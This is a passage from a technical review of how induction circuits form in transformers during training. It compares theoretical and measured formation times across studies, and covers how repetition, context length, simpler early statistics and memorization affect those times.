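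The proof relies on symmetry. All directions are equally likely for the items and labels, so rotating all of them in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the average gradient must stay the same too. But rotating the inputs also rotates the gradient. A block G of the gradient that relates items and labels to each other must therefore satisfy

$$E\,G\,E^\top = G$$

for every rotation or reflection E. If E reverses the sign of one coordinate, each off-diagonal entry in that row or column has to equal its own negative, so it is zero. If E swaps two coordinates, their diagonal entries have to be equal. G is therefore a single number times the identity matrix.

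Reversing the sign of the position vectors alone also leaves the data distribution unchanged, so blocks that relate position vectors to items or labels are zero. Blocks that relate two position vectors keep two numbers, one for matching them directly and one for matching them after the swap. This gives 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 at the output, and the strengths p, m and c are three of these 19. Weights that start at zero have this form, and every gradient step preserves it.

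### Why the time grows as N²

To find out how long the circuit takes to form, Muşat and colleagues made three more assumptions. Only p, m and c can change, the inputs are orthonormal (they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other), and the query always repeats the item in the last pair. The loss is then

$$\text{loss}=1-\frac{2c\,s}{s+2N-1}+\frac{c^2\,(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2},\qquad s=\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,e^{p}}{e^{p}+2N-2}\right)$$

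The fraction s/(s + 2N − 1) is the share of the query's attention that goes to the right label. When N is large and the strengths are still small, they grow at approximately these rates:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx\frac{1-c}{N},\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{c\,e^{p}}{2N^2},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}\approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

As in Reddy's formula, c emerges first, while attention is still uniform. The correct label is one of 2N tokens, so the signal is proportional to 1/N and c takes a time of order N to emerge.

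The signal for m is weaker because two averages dilute it. In the first layer, the correct label attends evenly to everything before it, so its item makes up about 1/(2N) of the label's attention output. In the second layer, the query gives that label about 1/(2N) of its attention. The signal is therefore of order 1/N², the product of these two fractions, and the time is of order N².

The previous-token strength p again has to wait for m. It then catches up quickly, and its time is also of order N².

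In the theorem, a strength emerges when it passes 1/2. With N = 100, the rates above give emergence times of about 70 units for c, 9,700 for m and 17,000 for p. With N = 200, the times are about 140, 39,000 and 69,000. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for c and quadruples the times for m and p.

A strength of 1/2 is a convenient threshold for the proof, but the network reaches it well before it can do the task. At that strength, with N = 100 and p = m = 1/2, the right label gets 0.502% of the attention, compared with 0.5% when attention is uniform. At the same rates, the loss would drop at about √(2π)N², or 25,000 units of time. This is later than the theorem's emergence time, but both times grow as N².

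### Which assumptions were tested

The weights still took the predicted 19-number form when Muşat and colleagues trained the simplified network on random batches, with inputs that were not exactly perpendicular and the query's pair anywhere in the context. The run described earlier, in which only p, m and c could change, supports the assumption of three trainable parameters.

There is also some evidence that the weights don't have to start at zero. The ordinary transformer whose weights the researchers inspected formed the same circuit from random initial weights. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the weights moved toward an equivalent structure during training. The follow-up proves that weights with this structure will keep it, but doesn't prove that other weights will approach it.

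The growth with N² has been tested more narrowly. The measured times followed the predicted curve in networks that met all the assumptions: parameters starting at zero, orthonormal inputs, a query matching the last pair, and only three trainable parameters. This tests the mathematics more than whether ordinary transformers behave the same way.

The assumption that the query's pair comes last probably matters most. Each label averages over all the tokens before it, so an early label's own item makes up a larger share of that average than the last label's does. With N = 100, the share is 0.5% for the last label but 3.3% on average across all labels. The average share shrinks roughly as (log N)/N, instead of 1/N for the last label. If the query's pair could be anywhere, the time to formation should therefore be shorter and grow more like N²/log N.

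### Attention to one relevant token

Zucchet and colleagues studied a simpler task that needs no matching. An input consists of T random vectors with d components each, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model has one adjustable attention score per position and one output matrix. It has to learn which position matters and which matrix to apply to the vector there.

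If both parts start at zero, two numbers describe the whole course of training: w, the progress of the output matrix toward the correct one, and u, the lead of the relevant position's score over the others. If the relevant vector appears B times in the input, these numbers at first grow at rates of

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{B}{T\sqrt d}\,(1+u),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}\approx\frac{B}{T\sqrt d}\,w$$

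The rate for u contains w, so attention has to wait for the output matrix. The time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction ε is about

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{2B}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2\,\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d}{B}\right)$$

The length of the plateau is proportional to T√d/B, apart from the slowly changing logarithm. In simulations, it was close to 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49 B^−0.99. Doubling the sequence length T or quadrupling the dimension d doubled the plateau, and doubling B halved it.

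The simulations used the simplified model, so Zucchet and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to see whether the same dependence holds in practice. They moved the relevant vector to a random position, marked it with an extra input feature, and used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The length of the plateau was proportional to d^1.29 (T/B)^0.80, so showing the relevant vector four times shortened the plateau by a factor of about three. They fitted a single exponent to the ratio T/B, which assumes that repetition and a shorter sequence have equivalent effects. The close fit supports that assumption, but they did not estimate separate exponents for T and B.

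### Repetition across sequences

A token can also recur from one training sequence to the next. Zucchet and colleagues modeled this by replacing the relevant vector with one fixed vector in a fraction ρ of the sequences. The simplified model's plateau is then proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{\rho^2 d+(1-\rho)^2}}$$

With 64 dimensions, using the fixed vector in a tenth of the sequences shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.2, and using it in half of them shortens it by a factor of four. The effect grows with the dimension. With 256 dimensions, using the vector in a tenth of the sequences shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8.

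The output matrix quickly learns the correct output for the fixed vector because that vector appears so often. This is enough to make attention to the right position useful. Once attention improves, the model gets a clearer signal for all other vectors too. The model therefore leaves the plateau earlier, even when Zucchet and colleagues test it only on sequences without the fixed vector.

The advantage is temporary. Models trained with more repetition learn the rest of the output matrix more slowly, since sequences with the fixed vector provide no examples of the other vectors. In the full transformer, repetition across sequences also shortened the plateau, especially at high dimensions, but the formula no longer fitted the measurements.

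### The associative-recall test

Neither version of this task needs an induction head, so Zucchet and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer on item-label pairs, a task often called associative recall. Items and labels came from the same vocabulary, and each sequence paired them differently, so memorizing pairs did not help. Attention that copies items to their labels developed only in the third layer, and attention that selects the right label only in the fourth. Both patterns sharpened at the same time, and accuracy rose in a single jump.

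Without repetition, the number of training steps needed to reach 5% accuracy was close to

$$0.55\;V^{0.79}\,N^{2.25}$$

where V is the vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary made the jump come about 1.7 times later, while doubling the number of pairs made it come almost five times later. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the number of pairs matters so much because the network has to learn two attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent. That is the same reasoning as for the two diluted averages behind Muşat and colleagues' N².

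Vocabulary size matters less, perhaps because the residual stream already carries token identities through the network, leaving less for the output side to learn. Its effect also fits Singh and colleagues' finding that more classes slow matching and more labels slow copying, although a single vocabulary size cannot separate the two.

Repetition sped up formation here too. Repeating the query's pair within the context made the circuit form up to about four times sooner. Choosing two tokens as the query more often than the others across the training data made it form up to about twice as soon. Zucchet and colleagues had expected repetition within the context to have a larger effect, because the time depends so strongly on N. They measured both effects on test sequences without repetition, so what the networks learned from repetitive data carried over to data without repetition.

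With too much repetition, the networks learned to choose the most frequent label instead. This often works when the query's pair appears several times, but it fails when every pair appears once. Some networks trained with a lot of repetition recovered late in training, probably because a few of their training sequences had no repeats. Chan and colleagues had designed their bursty sequences to block this shortcut.

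Part of the fourfold gain may come from an effect other than repetition. Zucchet and colleagues describe placing the query's pair in each of the N positions independently, with probability B/N. About 37% of contexts would then lack the answer at B = 1, compared with 5% at B = 3, so raising B also means that a larger share of training sequences contain the answer.

### Comparing the growth rates

Other work on similar circuits has found very different growth rates. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the time to formation was proportional to N, the number of tokens. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, derived a time proportional to N/log N for sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The table also includes Reddy's formula with three nested logits, whose growth rate follows from the slopes in the earlier worked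 example.

| Source | Task | Loss and training | Time grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Item and label in one token | Cross-entropy, small random start | N |
| Reddy's formula | Item and label in separate tokens | Cross-entropy, zero start | N^1.5 |
| Muşat and colleagues | Item and label in separate tokens | Squared error, zero start | N² |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Item and label in separate tokens | Cross-entropy, Adam | N^2.25 |
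| Gibson and colleagues | Each token depends on the last | Cross-entropy, gradient descent | N/log N |

Cross-entropy is the name of the logarithmic loss in Reddy's formula, which is also the usual loss for predicting tokens.

The most important difference between Nguyen and Reddy's task and Muşat and colleagues' is the format of the pairs. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label in one token. The query can match the item directly and read off the label, so the network needs only one attention layer and no previous-token head. Only one average dilutes the signal, so the time scales with N instead of N². They predict a time of about √(2π)N when the matching strength starts near zero. The constant is the same as in the 25,000 example because the rates for their output and matching strengths have almost the same form as those for m and p here, with N in place of N².

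The loss function also affects the time to formation. With squared error, c levels off near 1 during the plateau, because a larger c would make the output overshoot. With cross-entropy and many more labels than pairs, c can keep growing throughout the guessing phase, which speeds up m. In Reddy's formula with L = 4N, the loss drops at about 97 units of time for 8 pairs, 250 for 16 and 690 for 32. Each doubling of the number of pairs multiplies the time by about 2.7, and the factor approaches 2^1.5, or 2.8, for long contexts. Changing the loss function can therefore change the exponent even if the circuit stays the same.

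Initialization seems less able to explain the difference. In Muşat and colleagues' equations, raising the initial value of p or m by a fixed amount shortens the plateau, but its length still grows as N². In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the initial matching strength multiplies the time by an exponential factor, which makes individual runs vary widely but does not change the growth with N. Nguyen and Reddy measured the median of about 100 runs for each context length.

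Nguyen and Reddy also found linear growth in a two-layer transformer. This is unsurprising if each item and its label shared a token, because the network then didn't need its second layer. If items and labels were in separate tokens, neither the format nor the loss function can explain the linear growth.

The agreement between N² and N^2.25 may be partly a coincidence. Muşat and colleagues' time is for gradient descent with very small steps, while Zucchet and colleagues counted steps of Adam. On Zucchet and colleagues' task with one relevant vector, a one-layer transformer's plateau grew as T^1.07 with ordinary gradient descent but only as T^0.57 with Adam, which was up to almost a hundred times faster. Adam might also have lowered the exponent for associative recall. But Zucchet and colleagues needed lower learning rates for large vocabularies and many pairs, which could have raised the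 exponent. Separating these effects would take experiments that change the token format, the loss and the optimizer one at a time in the same network.

### When longer contexts contain more evidence

The contexts that Gibson and colleagues used also differ in that each sequence moves between ten states according to its own table of probabilities. The network must estimate what usually follows the current state, which has occurred about 26 times on average in 256 tokens. A longer context therefore contains more distractors, but also proportionally more examples to learn from.

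The two averages still dilute the signal from each example. For a relevant token at position i, the first layer contributes a factor of about 1/i, and the query's attention contributes 1/N. But the relevant tokens are spread over the whole sequence, and 1/i summed over all positions is about log N. The total signal for m is then of order (log N)/N, compared with 1/N² when only the last pair is relevant. This larger signal is why formation is much faster.

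The previous-token strength p also starts growing early in this task. A sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier, so attending to the previous token helps a little even without the second layer. To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state with a random draw, which removes the short-range pattern. As their theory predicted, p then grew in proportion to the square of training time instead of steadily from the start. The backward order of learning therefore depends partly on the data.

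Experiments confirmed the N/log N growth in a two-layer transformer trained with a simple optimizer and relative positions, with its first feed-forward layer removed. The theory does not capture training with more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

This result is for networks trained only on the last prediction in each sequence. Language models train on every position, including early ones with few distractors. For this case, Gibson and colleagues' theory gives a time of about 2N/(log N)², which for 1,024 tokens is less than a third as long as when training on only the last prediction. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that in language-model pretraining, induction heads even form in fewer steps when contexts are longer, though after more tokens.

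*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Adding time steps to the context shortened the plateau up to some length, because the extra steps gave the model more information about the rule. Beyond that length, adding more steps made the plateau longer.

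### Burstiness as a shorter effective context

Muşat and colleagues hypothesize that burstiness helps because it shortens the distance between items of the same class, which reduces the effective context length. They did not test this.

In their own model, the circuit forms more slowly when more tokens share the attention. Distance cannot be the reason, because the position vectors are random and a pair two places away is no easier to find than one twenty places away. The hypothesis makes more sense if the effective length is N/B, the number of pairs in the context divided by the number of copies of the relevant pair.

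Zucchet and colleagues' simplified model behaves exactly this way because sequence length and repetition enter its equations only as T/B. Their two-layer transformer follows the same pattern. These results agree with the earlier extension of Reddy's formula to repeated classes, in which repetition makes c start growing sooner.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* provides part of the missing theory for a full induction circuit. Its theorem on burstiness shows that the gradient for the circuit is proportional to B, the number of copies of the relevant pair in the context, when the context contains many more pairs than B. This is because each copy contributes the same signal and the distractors' contributions average out to zero.

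The strengths speed each other up, so a gradient B times as large can shorten the formation time by more than a factor of B. With squared error, c levels off near B instead of 1 when B² is much smaller than N. The rate for m contains both c and the number of relevant labels, so it grows by a factor of about B², and the time becomes proportional to (N/B)², as the hypothesis predicts.

With cross-entropy, repeating pairs only approximately matches the effect of shortening the context. In Reddy's formula with many labels, two copies of each pair should roughly halve the time to formation, while halving the context length would shorten it by a factor of about 2.8.

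We cannot tell from the associative-recall experiments which version is right for real induction heads. With the measured exponent of 2.25, we'd expect shortening the context to a little over half its length to give a fourfold speedup. But Zucchet and colleagues fitted no formula for B on this task, and some of their gain may have come from more contexts containing the answer.

The experiments show that repetition and a shorter context are not fully interchangeable, since repetition created the shortcut of choosing the most frequent label, which shortening the context would not do. Zucchet and colleagues argue that faster formation also explains why burstiness favors in-context over in-weights learning. Their argument fits Reddy's account of a race between the two, but their recall task had no fixed pairs to memorize, so it measured only in-context learning.

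Muşat and colleagues also propose other ways to shorten the effective context, such as special position encodings. If an encoding made untrained attention favor nearby tokens, attention would be spread over fewer tokens, and the distance between copies of an item would matter. Copies placed close together should then help more than the same number spread across the context. Varying the spacing while keeping B and N fixed would test this directly.

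## Simpler predictions that are learned first

Before an induction circuit forms, a network usually predicts somewhat better than chance. In Reddy's task, it guesses one of the labels in the context, which helps the circuit start to form. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar early stage on another kind of data, but its results suggest that this stage delays the circuit there.

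### Reading a Markov chain from its context

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each possible preceding token. Edelman and colleagues drew a new matrix for every training sequence, with all possible rows equally likely, and generated 100 tokens from it. They mostly used vocabularies of two or three tokens. Because the matrix is always new, a network gains nothing by memorizing probabilities and has to estimate them from the sequence.

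Suppose the sequence so far is "a b c a b a c b b a". The table shows three ways to predict the next token.

| Prediction | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Single-token counts | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Pair counts | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Single-token counts, or unigram statistics, are simply how often each token has occurred. Pair counts, or bigram statistics, take into account that the last token is an a. Earlier in the sequence, b followed a twice and c followed it once. If all matrix rows are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each of these counts:

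$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k}$$

Here n_ij is the number of times j followed i, n_i is the number of times any token followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. This gives a probability of 3/6 for b, 2/6 for c and 1/6 for a.

One attention layer can predict from single-token counts by attending evenly to the whole sequence. Predicting from pair counts requires an induction circuit. Suppose the current token is a, and a has appeared three times before, followed by b the first two times and by c the third. The previous-token head copies each earlier a to the position after it, and the induction head attends equally to those three positions, so it outputs two-thirds b and one-third c. A head that attended only to the latest match would predict c. Edelman and colleagues call a head that averages over all the matches a statistical induction head.

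With two tokens and a long context, the average loss is 0.69 nats for uniform predictions, 0.56 for predictions based on single-token counts and 0.48 for predictions based on pair counts. Using single-token counts therefore achieves about 60% of the reduction in loss that pair counts can achieve.

### From single tokens to pairs

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on this task and compared their outputs with each of the three predictions throughout training. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. The networks' predictions were nearly uniform at first and quickly moved close to those based on single-token counts. They stayed there for a long time with little improvement, then switched abruptly to pair counts and came close to the lowest possible loss. Ten networks with different random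 starting values all followed this course, although the switch came at different times. One-layer networks never improved noticeably on single-token counts, even with eight times as much training.

When each token depended on the two before it, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages, with a stage based on triple counts following the one based on pair counts. Networks with one head per layer did no better than predictions based on pair counts.

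To see which layer learns first, Edelman and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model without softmax. It has one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and another for which tokens match in the second layer. The weights within each set start equal. With two tokens, the first gradient step strengthens matches between identical tokens about four times as much as matches between different ones. The same step mostly moves the first layer toward attending to the current token, which does not help the circuit. The preceding position has the largest weight only after the second step.

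The matching strength m therefore begins to develop before the previous-token strength p, as in Reddy's formula. The evidence for this order was less clear in the transformers. The simple model spent little or no time predicting from single-token counts, so it explains the order in which the layers develop better than it explains the plateau.

The analysis also predicts that the first layer should develop some attention to the tokens three and five places back, although only the preceding token is useful. In a chain where both tokens repeat with the same probability a, tokens d places apart have a correlation of λ^d, where λ = 2a − 1. The signal for looking back d places depends on the average of λ^(d+1) over all chains and on a factor that shrinks with distance. Chains that tend to repeat and chains that tend to alternate are equally common, so the average is zero when d is even. When d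 is odd, the average is positive, at 1/3 for one place back, 1/5 for three and 1/7 for five. Edelman and colleagues also found this alternating pattern in the transformers, shortly before the loss dropped.

### Why training slows at each stage

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, showed that the loss is almost flat around each of the simpler predictions. For any weight θ, the slope of the loss is

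$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v\big(\hat P(v)-P(v)\big)\,\frac{\partial\ln\hat P(v)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where P̂(v) is the network's probability for the next token v, P(v) is the true one, and the average runs over sequences.

Suppose b makes up 40% of the tokens in a chain but 50% of those that follow an a. A network that uses single-token counts always gives b a probability of 40%. This is 10 points too low after an a and too high on average after other tokens, so the errors cancel overall. They would still produce a slope in the loss if changing a weight affected the prediction after an a differently from the prediction after other tokens.

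In the configuration that Varre and colleagues analyzed, no single weight can do that, because both layers would have to change at once. The first layer passes on no information about earlier tokens, so a change in the second layer alone has nothing to match. The second layer ignores the first layer's output, so a change in the first layer alone has no effect. The same argument applies to pair counts when the data depends on triples, and to every longer combination.

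The slope is zero only if the contexts are infinitely long, which makes the counts exact, and the weights are infinitely large, which makes the attention fully concentrated. The theorem also describes only where training slows down, not how long a network stays there or how it leaves.

Varre and colleagues then trained a simplified two-layer transformer with two first-layer heads on sequences of 32 tokens, where each token depended on the two before it. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. At the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the preceding token, although one head would have been enough for pair counts. The loss dropped again when one of the heads moved to the token two places back. Here the simpler solution built a part that the final circuit uses, since matching on two tokens still requires a head that attends to the preceding one. But the experiment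 did not test whether the network would have learned triples faster or more slowly without the pair stage.

### Making single-token counts less useful

A model may plateau at a simpler solution without that solution causing the delay. To test whether it does, Edelman and colleagues varied how well single-token counts predict the next token.

Edelman and colleagues used two tokens, a and b. Let x be the probability of an a after an a, and y the probability of an a after a b. If y is close to x, the preceding token hardly matters, and single-token counts are nearly optimal. If y is close to 1 − x, both tokens are about equally common in the long run, and single-token counts are nearly useless. They trained transformers on a range of distributions between these extremes and tested all of them on the original distribution.

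The networks learned faster when single-token counts carried less information, and there was no long plateau when the counts carried none. Edelman and colleagues give no figure for the delay and conclude only that the single-token solution may slow the circuit's formation. Their simple model suggests how it might do so, since the first gradient step pulls the first layer toward the current token only when single-token counts are informative.

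However, the experiment also made neighboring tokens depend on each other much more strongly. In the original task, x and y are independent, and knowing the preceding token lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats compared with single-token counts. With y = 1 − x, it lowers the loss by about 0.19 nats. This stronger dependence should speed up the circuit's formation even if single-token counts do no harm. When y is close to x, pair counts offer almost no advantage, so slow learning is expected. Varying how common the tokens are while keeping the dependence between neighbors fixed would separate the two explanations.

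### An early rule that does not compete

Language models also learn simple statistics early. *Position* (2026) describes findings that their predictions correlate with overall token frequencies very early in training, and that they soon develop a small subnetwork that predicts the next token from the preceding one. These statistics appear to be stored in the weights, unlike the counts in Edelman and colleagues' task.

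*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how a network moves from a fixed rule of this kind to an induction head. The tokens are random numbers, and the network has to produce two outputs. The first follows a fixed rule and is always the token two places before the last. The second is what an ideal induction head would output. The fixed rule has κ times as much weight in the target as the induction part. Each output has its own head in the second layer, and Wang and colleagues trained the first layer beforehand until it attended entirely to the preceding token.

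The network learns the fixed rule almost at once. The loss on that output falls by at least 99% while the loss on the induction output falls by no more than 1%. A plateau follows, then an abrupt drop. For long sequences and small starting weights, the length of the plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\kappa)^2\,T\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

where T is the number of tokens, σ is the size of the starting weights, and w determines how sharply the target's induction head distinguishes matching tokens from others. Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau. So does starting the weights at 0.01 instead of 0.1. Raising κ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long, and so does halving w.

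The starting weights matter because matching depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the product grows exponentially from a very small value, whereas the fixed rule depends on a single position weight that grows quickly from the start. The time to learn matching grows with T, rather than with T² as in Muşat and colleagues' analysis, presumably because the previous-token head is already in place and only one average dilutes the signal.

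In this model, learning the fixed rule does not delay the induction head, because the two outputs have separate errors and separate heads. A larger κ lengthens the plateau only because it shrinks the induction part of the target. Without the fixed rule, the plateau would be just as long if the induction part stayed the same size. A network can therefore learn a simple rule first and then switch abruptly to induction even when the rule causes no delay.

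### Training a part or removing the loss

Learning an early strategy can train a part that the induction circuit needs, or it can remove errors that would otherwise have driven the circuit's growth. The second effect can occur only if the early strategy and the circuit reduce the same errors, as they do in Edelman and colleagues' task but not in Wang and colleagues'.

When Reddy made guessing among the context's labels useless, the simplified network usually failed to learn to copy, but when Edelman and colleagues made single-token counts useless, the induction circuit formed sooner. Their opposite conclusions are still puzzling because guessing and counting are nearly the same computation. Both average over the context and predict whatever is in it.

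One likely reason is where the network does the averaging. In Reddy's stripped-down network, the labels reach the classifier only through the second attention layer, so guessing has to train the output strength c, which the induction circuit also needs. A standard transformer can compute the average in the first layer instead. Gibson and colleagues traced the single-token stage in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, and found that the first attention layer did the averaging and the first feed-forward layer turned the result into a prediction. Computing single-token counts this way need not train the induction head's output. It also uses the first attention layer for averaging, but the induction circuit needs that layer to attend to the preceding token.

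The tasks also differ in how much a network depends on learning an easier prediction first. Reddy's network has to find one correct label among eight pairs in the context, and without guessing, the loss is almost flat at the start. In a chain of 100 tokens with two possible values, the current token has already occurred about 50 times on average. These matches give the second layer a much stronger signal, so the network probably doesn't need an easier first step.

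Single-token counts can even help the previous-token head. In their simplified model, Gibson and colleagues gave separate weights to the routes by which a token can reach the output. During the plateau, the routes through the first attention layer, through the second, and through both contribute equally to the single-token prediction. In a rough calculation, the loss there depends only on the product of the strengths p and m, so the circuit could start growing with both positive, as it should, or both negative. A more careful calculation gives small slopes in the loss that favor positive values of both.

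The slope for p, which reflects the chains' slight tendency to return to their state from two steps earlier, comes mainly from the route through the first layer alone. This route starts the previous-token head forming, although the finished circuit does not use it. The solution that uses this route can still delay the circuit overall, because it also removes much of the loss.

*Strategy Coopetition* provides more direct evidence, because Singh and colleagues measured in separate experiments how one strategy helps the induction circuit and how it hinders it. The strategy uses both the weights and the context. Suppose foxes have had the label 3 throughout training and the network receives "hen 3, elk 8, fox". It answers 3 because that label is in the context and belongs to foxes, even though it is next to a hen. This strategy uses largely the same second layer as an induction circuit. It develops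 more slowly than copying, so it is more a rival to the circuit than a step towards it.

Singh and colleagues first trained a network only on sequences like this one, which copying cannot solve, and saved its weights at various times. They then put the second layer and output weights from each snapshot into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on sequences with changing labels, which only copying can solve. Only weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training allowed the new network to learn copying. The rival strategy therefore trains parts that the circuit can use, but Singh and colleagues suspect that these later become too specialized.

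In the second experiment, they continued training the original network from each snapshot on data that both strategies could solve. When training resumed from an early snapshot, the network learned to copy for a while before the rival strategy took over again, but from a late snapshot it never learned to copy. By the late snapshots, the rival strategy had already removed most of the loss, and the first experiment indicates that the second layer had also become unsuitable for copying.

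## Class count and the race with memorization

Reddy suggested that more classes favor copying because they slow memorization, which competes with copying. Nguyen and Reddy developed this idea into a theory that predicts how the number of classes needed for copying depends on context length.

### A single attention layer and a memory

The training data in their task consists of K items, each a random vector with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each context contains N = 100 of them, and the query is an exact copy of one item in the context. Because each item shares a token with its label, the circuit is only the matching half of an induction circuit. It has the strengths m and c, but no previous-token head and no p.

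The attention layer is followed by a three-layer feed-forward network that can memorize labels. With far fewer than 10,000 items, the trained model memorized the labels and failed on new items. With far more, it copied labels from the context and memorized almost nothing, and the change between these two outcomes was sharp.

To explain it, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model in which memory and attention each produce a logit, and the two logits add up:

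$$z=\varphi(x)+c\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{m\,x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{m\,x_k\cdot x}}$$

Here x is the query, the x_j are the items in the context and the ℓ_j are their labels. A positive z favors the label +1. The memorizing network φ receives only the query, and the attention part has only two parameters, m and c. Each of the 100 items gets 1% of the attention when m is 0, but the matching item gets about 97% when m is 8.

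The clean separation is an assumption. In the transformer, the output of attention passes through the same feed-forward network that does the memorizing. The theory's main predictions were therefore tested on the transformer as well as on the simpler model.

### How memorization slows the circuit

While m and c are small, they grow at rates of about

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{E}{N}\left(e^{m}-a\,c\right),\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{E}{N}\,c\,e^{m}$$

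E is the average probability that the memorizing network gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls towards zero as the network memorizes. The number a also depends on the memorizing network and lies between 0 and 1. The term containing a limits c, because a large c amplifies the noise from the labels of the other 99 items.

c grows even when m is zero. If 55 of the 100 items in a context have the label +1, the query's label is +1 with probability 55%, so guessing the majority label is better than guessing at random. This corresponds to the guessing phase in Reddy's network. Once c is positive, m can grow too.

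Memorization affects the circuit only through E and a. When the memorizing network has removed half of the error, c and m grow about half as fast. The circuit's effect on memorization is negligible at first, because the attention part barely changes the loss until the circuit forms. The memorizing network therefore learns at full speed during the plateau, while only the remaining error drives the circuit's formation.

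### Formation time and memorization time

To find out how long the circuit takes, suppose first that there are too many items to memorize, so that E stays at one half. Let c start at zero and m at a small value m₀. Early on, the term with a is small enough to ignore. Dividing one growth equation by the other then gives dc/dm = 1/c, so c = √(2(m − m₀)). Substituting this into the equation for m and integrating until m becomes very large gives

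$$t_{\text{form}}\approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-m_0}$$

With N = 100, this is about 251 units of time if m₀ is 0 and 413 if m₀ is −0.5. Ignoring the term with a makes the estimate a little too short. Integrating both equations numerically, starting from a = 0.5, gives about 273 units instead of 251.

When the network can memorize, the growth of c and m slows down as E falls. A unit of training time then counts only in proportion to the error that remains. The total that training can ever provide is

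$$t_{\text{mem}}=2\int_0^\infty E(t)\,dt$$

Nguyen and Reddy interpret t_mem as the time the model takes to memorize the data. The circuit forms only if its formation time, t_form, is shorter than t_mem, because otherwise memorization eliminates the error first.

The formation time does not depend on K, since a single number m controls matching for all items. The memorization time does. Existing theory could not predict it, so they trained memorizing networks on their own with K between 500 and 50,000 and measured it. It grew as K^0.7, which means that doubling the number of items multiplied it by about 1.6. Setting the two times equal gives the critical number of items:

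$$K^*\propto\left(N\,e^{-m_0}\right)^{1/0.7}$$

The exponent 1/0.7 is about 1.43, so doubling the context length multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. Starting m at −0.5 instead of 0 doubles the critical number. The theory doesn't give the constant in front, so the value of about 10,000 items for N = 100 comes from experiment.

More classes can thus help a circuit form without making it form faster. In the tasks where memorization did not help, a larger class count only made matching harder to learn.

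### Testing the predictions

Nguyen and Reddy found the transformer's critical number of items for several context lengths. It grew as a power of context length with an exponent of 1.41, close to the theory's prediction of 1.43. This is a demanding test of the theory because the prediction came from memorizing networks trained without any attention layer.

The theory also predicts that runs near the critical number will split into two groups. The table shows why, using a made-up example in which E falls exponentially, t_mem is 300, and N is 100. It gives the time when the circuit forms for different starting values of m.

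| Initial m | Time needed at full error | Actual time to formation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 205 | 346 |
| 0 | 251 | 541 |
| −0.1 | 277 | 771 |
| −0.2 | 306 | never |

Most runs either form the circuit fairly early or don't form it at all. In this example, the circuit would form after time 1,000 only if m started between about −0.18 and −0.14. In the experiment, about 250 transformers trained with K = 9,666 and different random starting values fell into these two groups, with few in between.

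A split like this can mislead a researcher who trains only a few networks for each setting. Near the critical number, networks trained on identical data can learn either to copy or to memorize, so a small change in K may appear to have a large effect or none.

### When the labels are exactly balanced

The majority guess is what gets c started, and it requires that one label be more common than the other. To remove it, Nguyen and Reddy used contexts with exactly 50 labels of each kind. The rate for c near the start then becomes

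$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{E}{N}\left(e^{m}-1\right)$$

Both rates are now zero when m and c are zero, so the origin is the same kind of saddle point as in Reddy's formula when every context contained every label. One path down from it leads to the circuit, and another leads to a poor solution.

Even in runs that go in the right direction, m and c grow slowly at first. With N = 100 and no memorization, they take about 460 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, which is longer than the whole process takes with ordinary contexts. This delay gives the memorizing network more time to remove the error.

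Accordingly, far fewer of the roughly 20 transformer runs at each K learned to copy, and those that did needed a much larger K. Even with 31,336 items, about three times the usual critical number, many runs never learned to copy, and some got stuck at intermediate accuracies that had not occurred before. Random contexts of 100 items have only a slight majority, typically around 55 to 45, but this was enough to make copying reliable at large K.

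### Why a Zipf distribution keeps the race open

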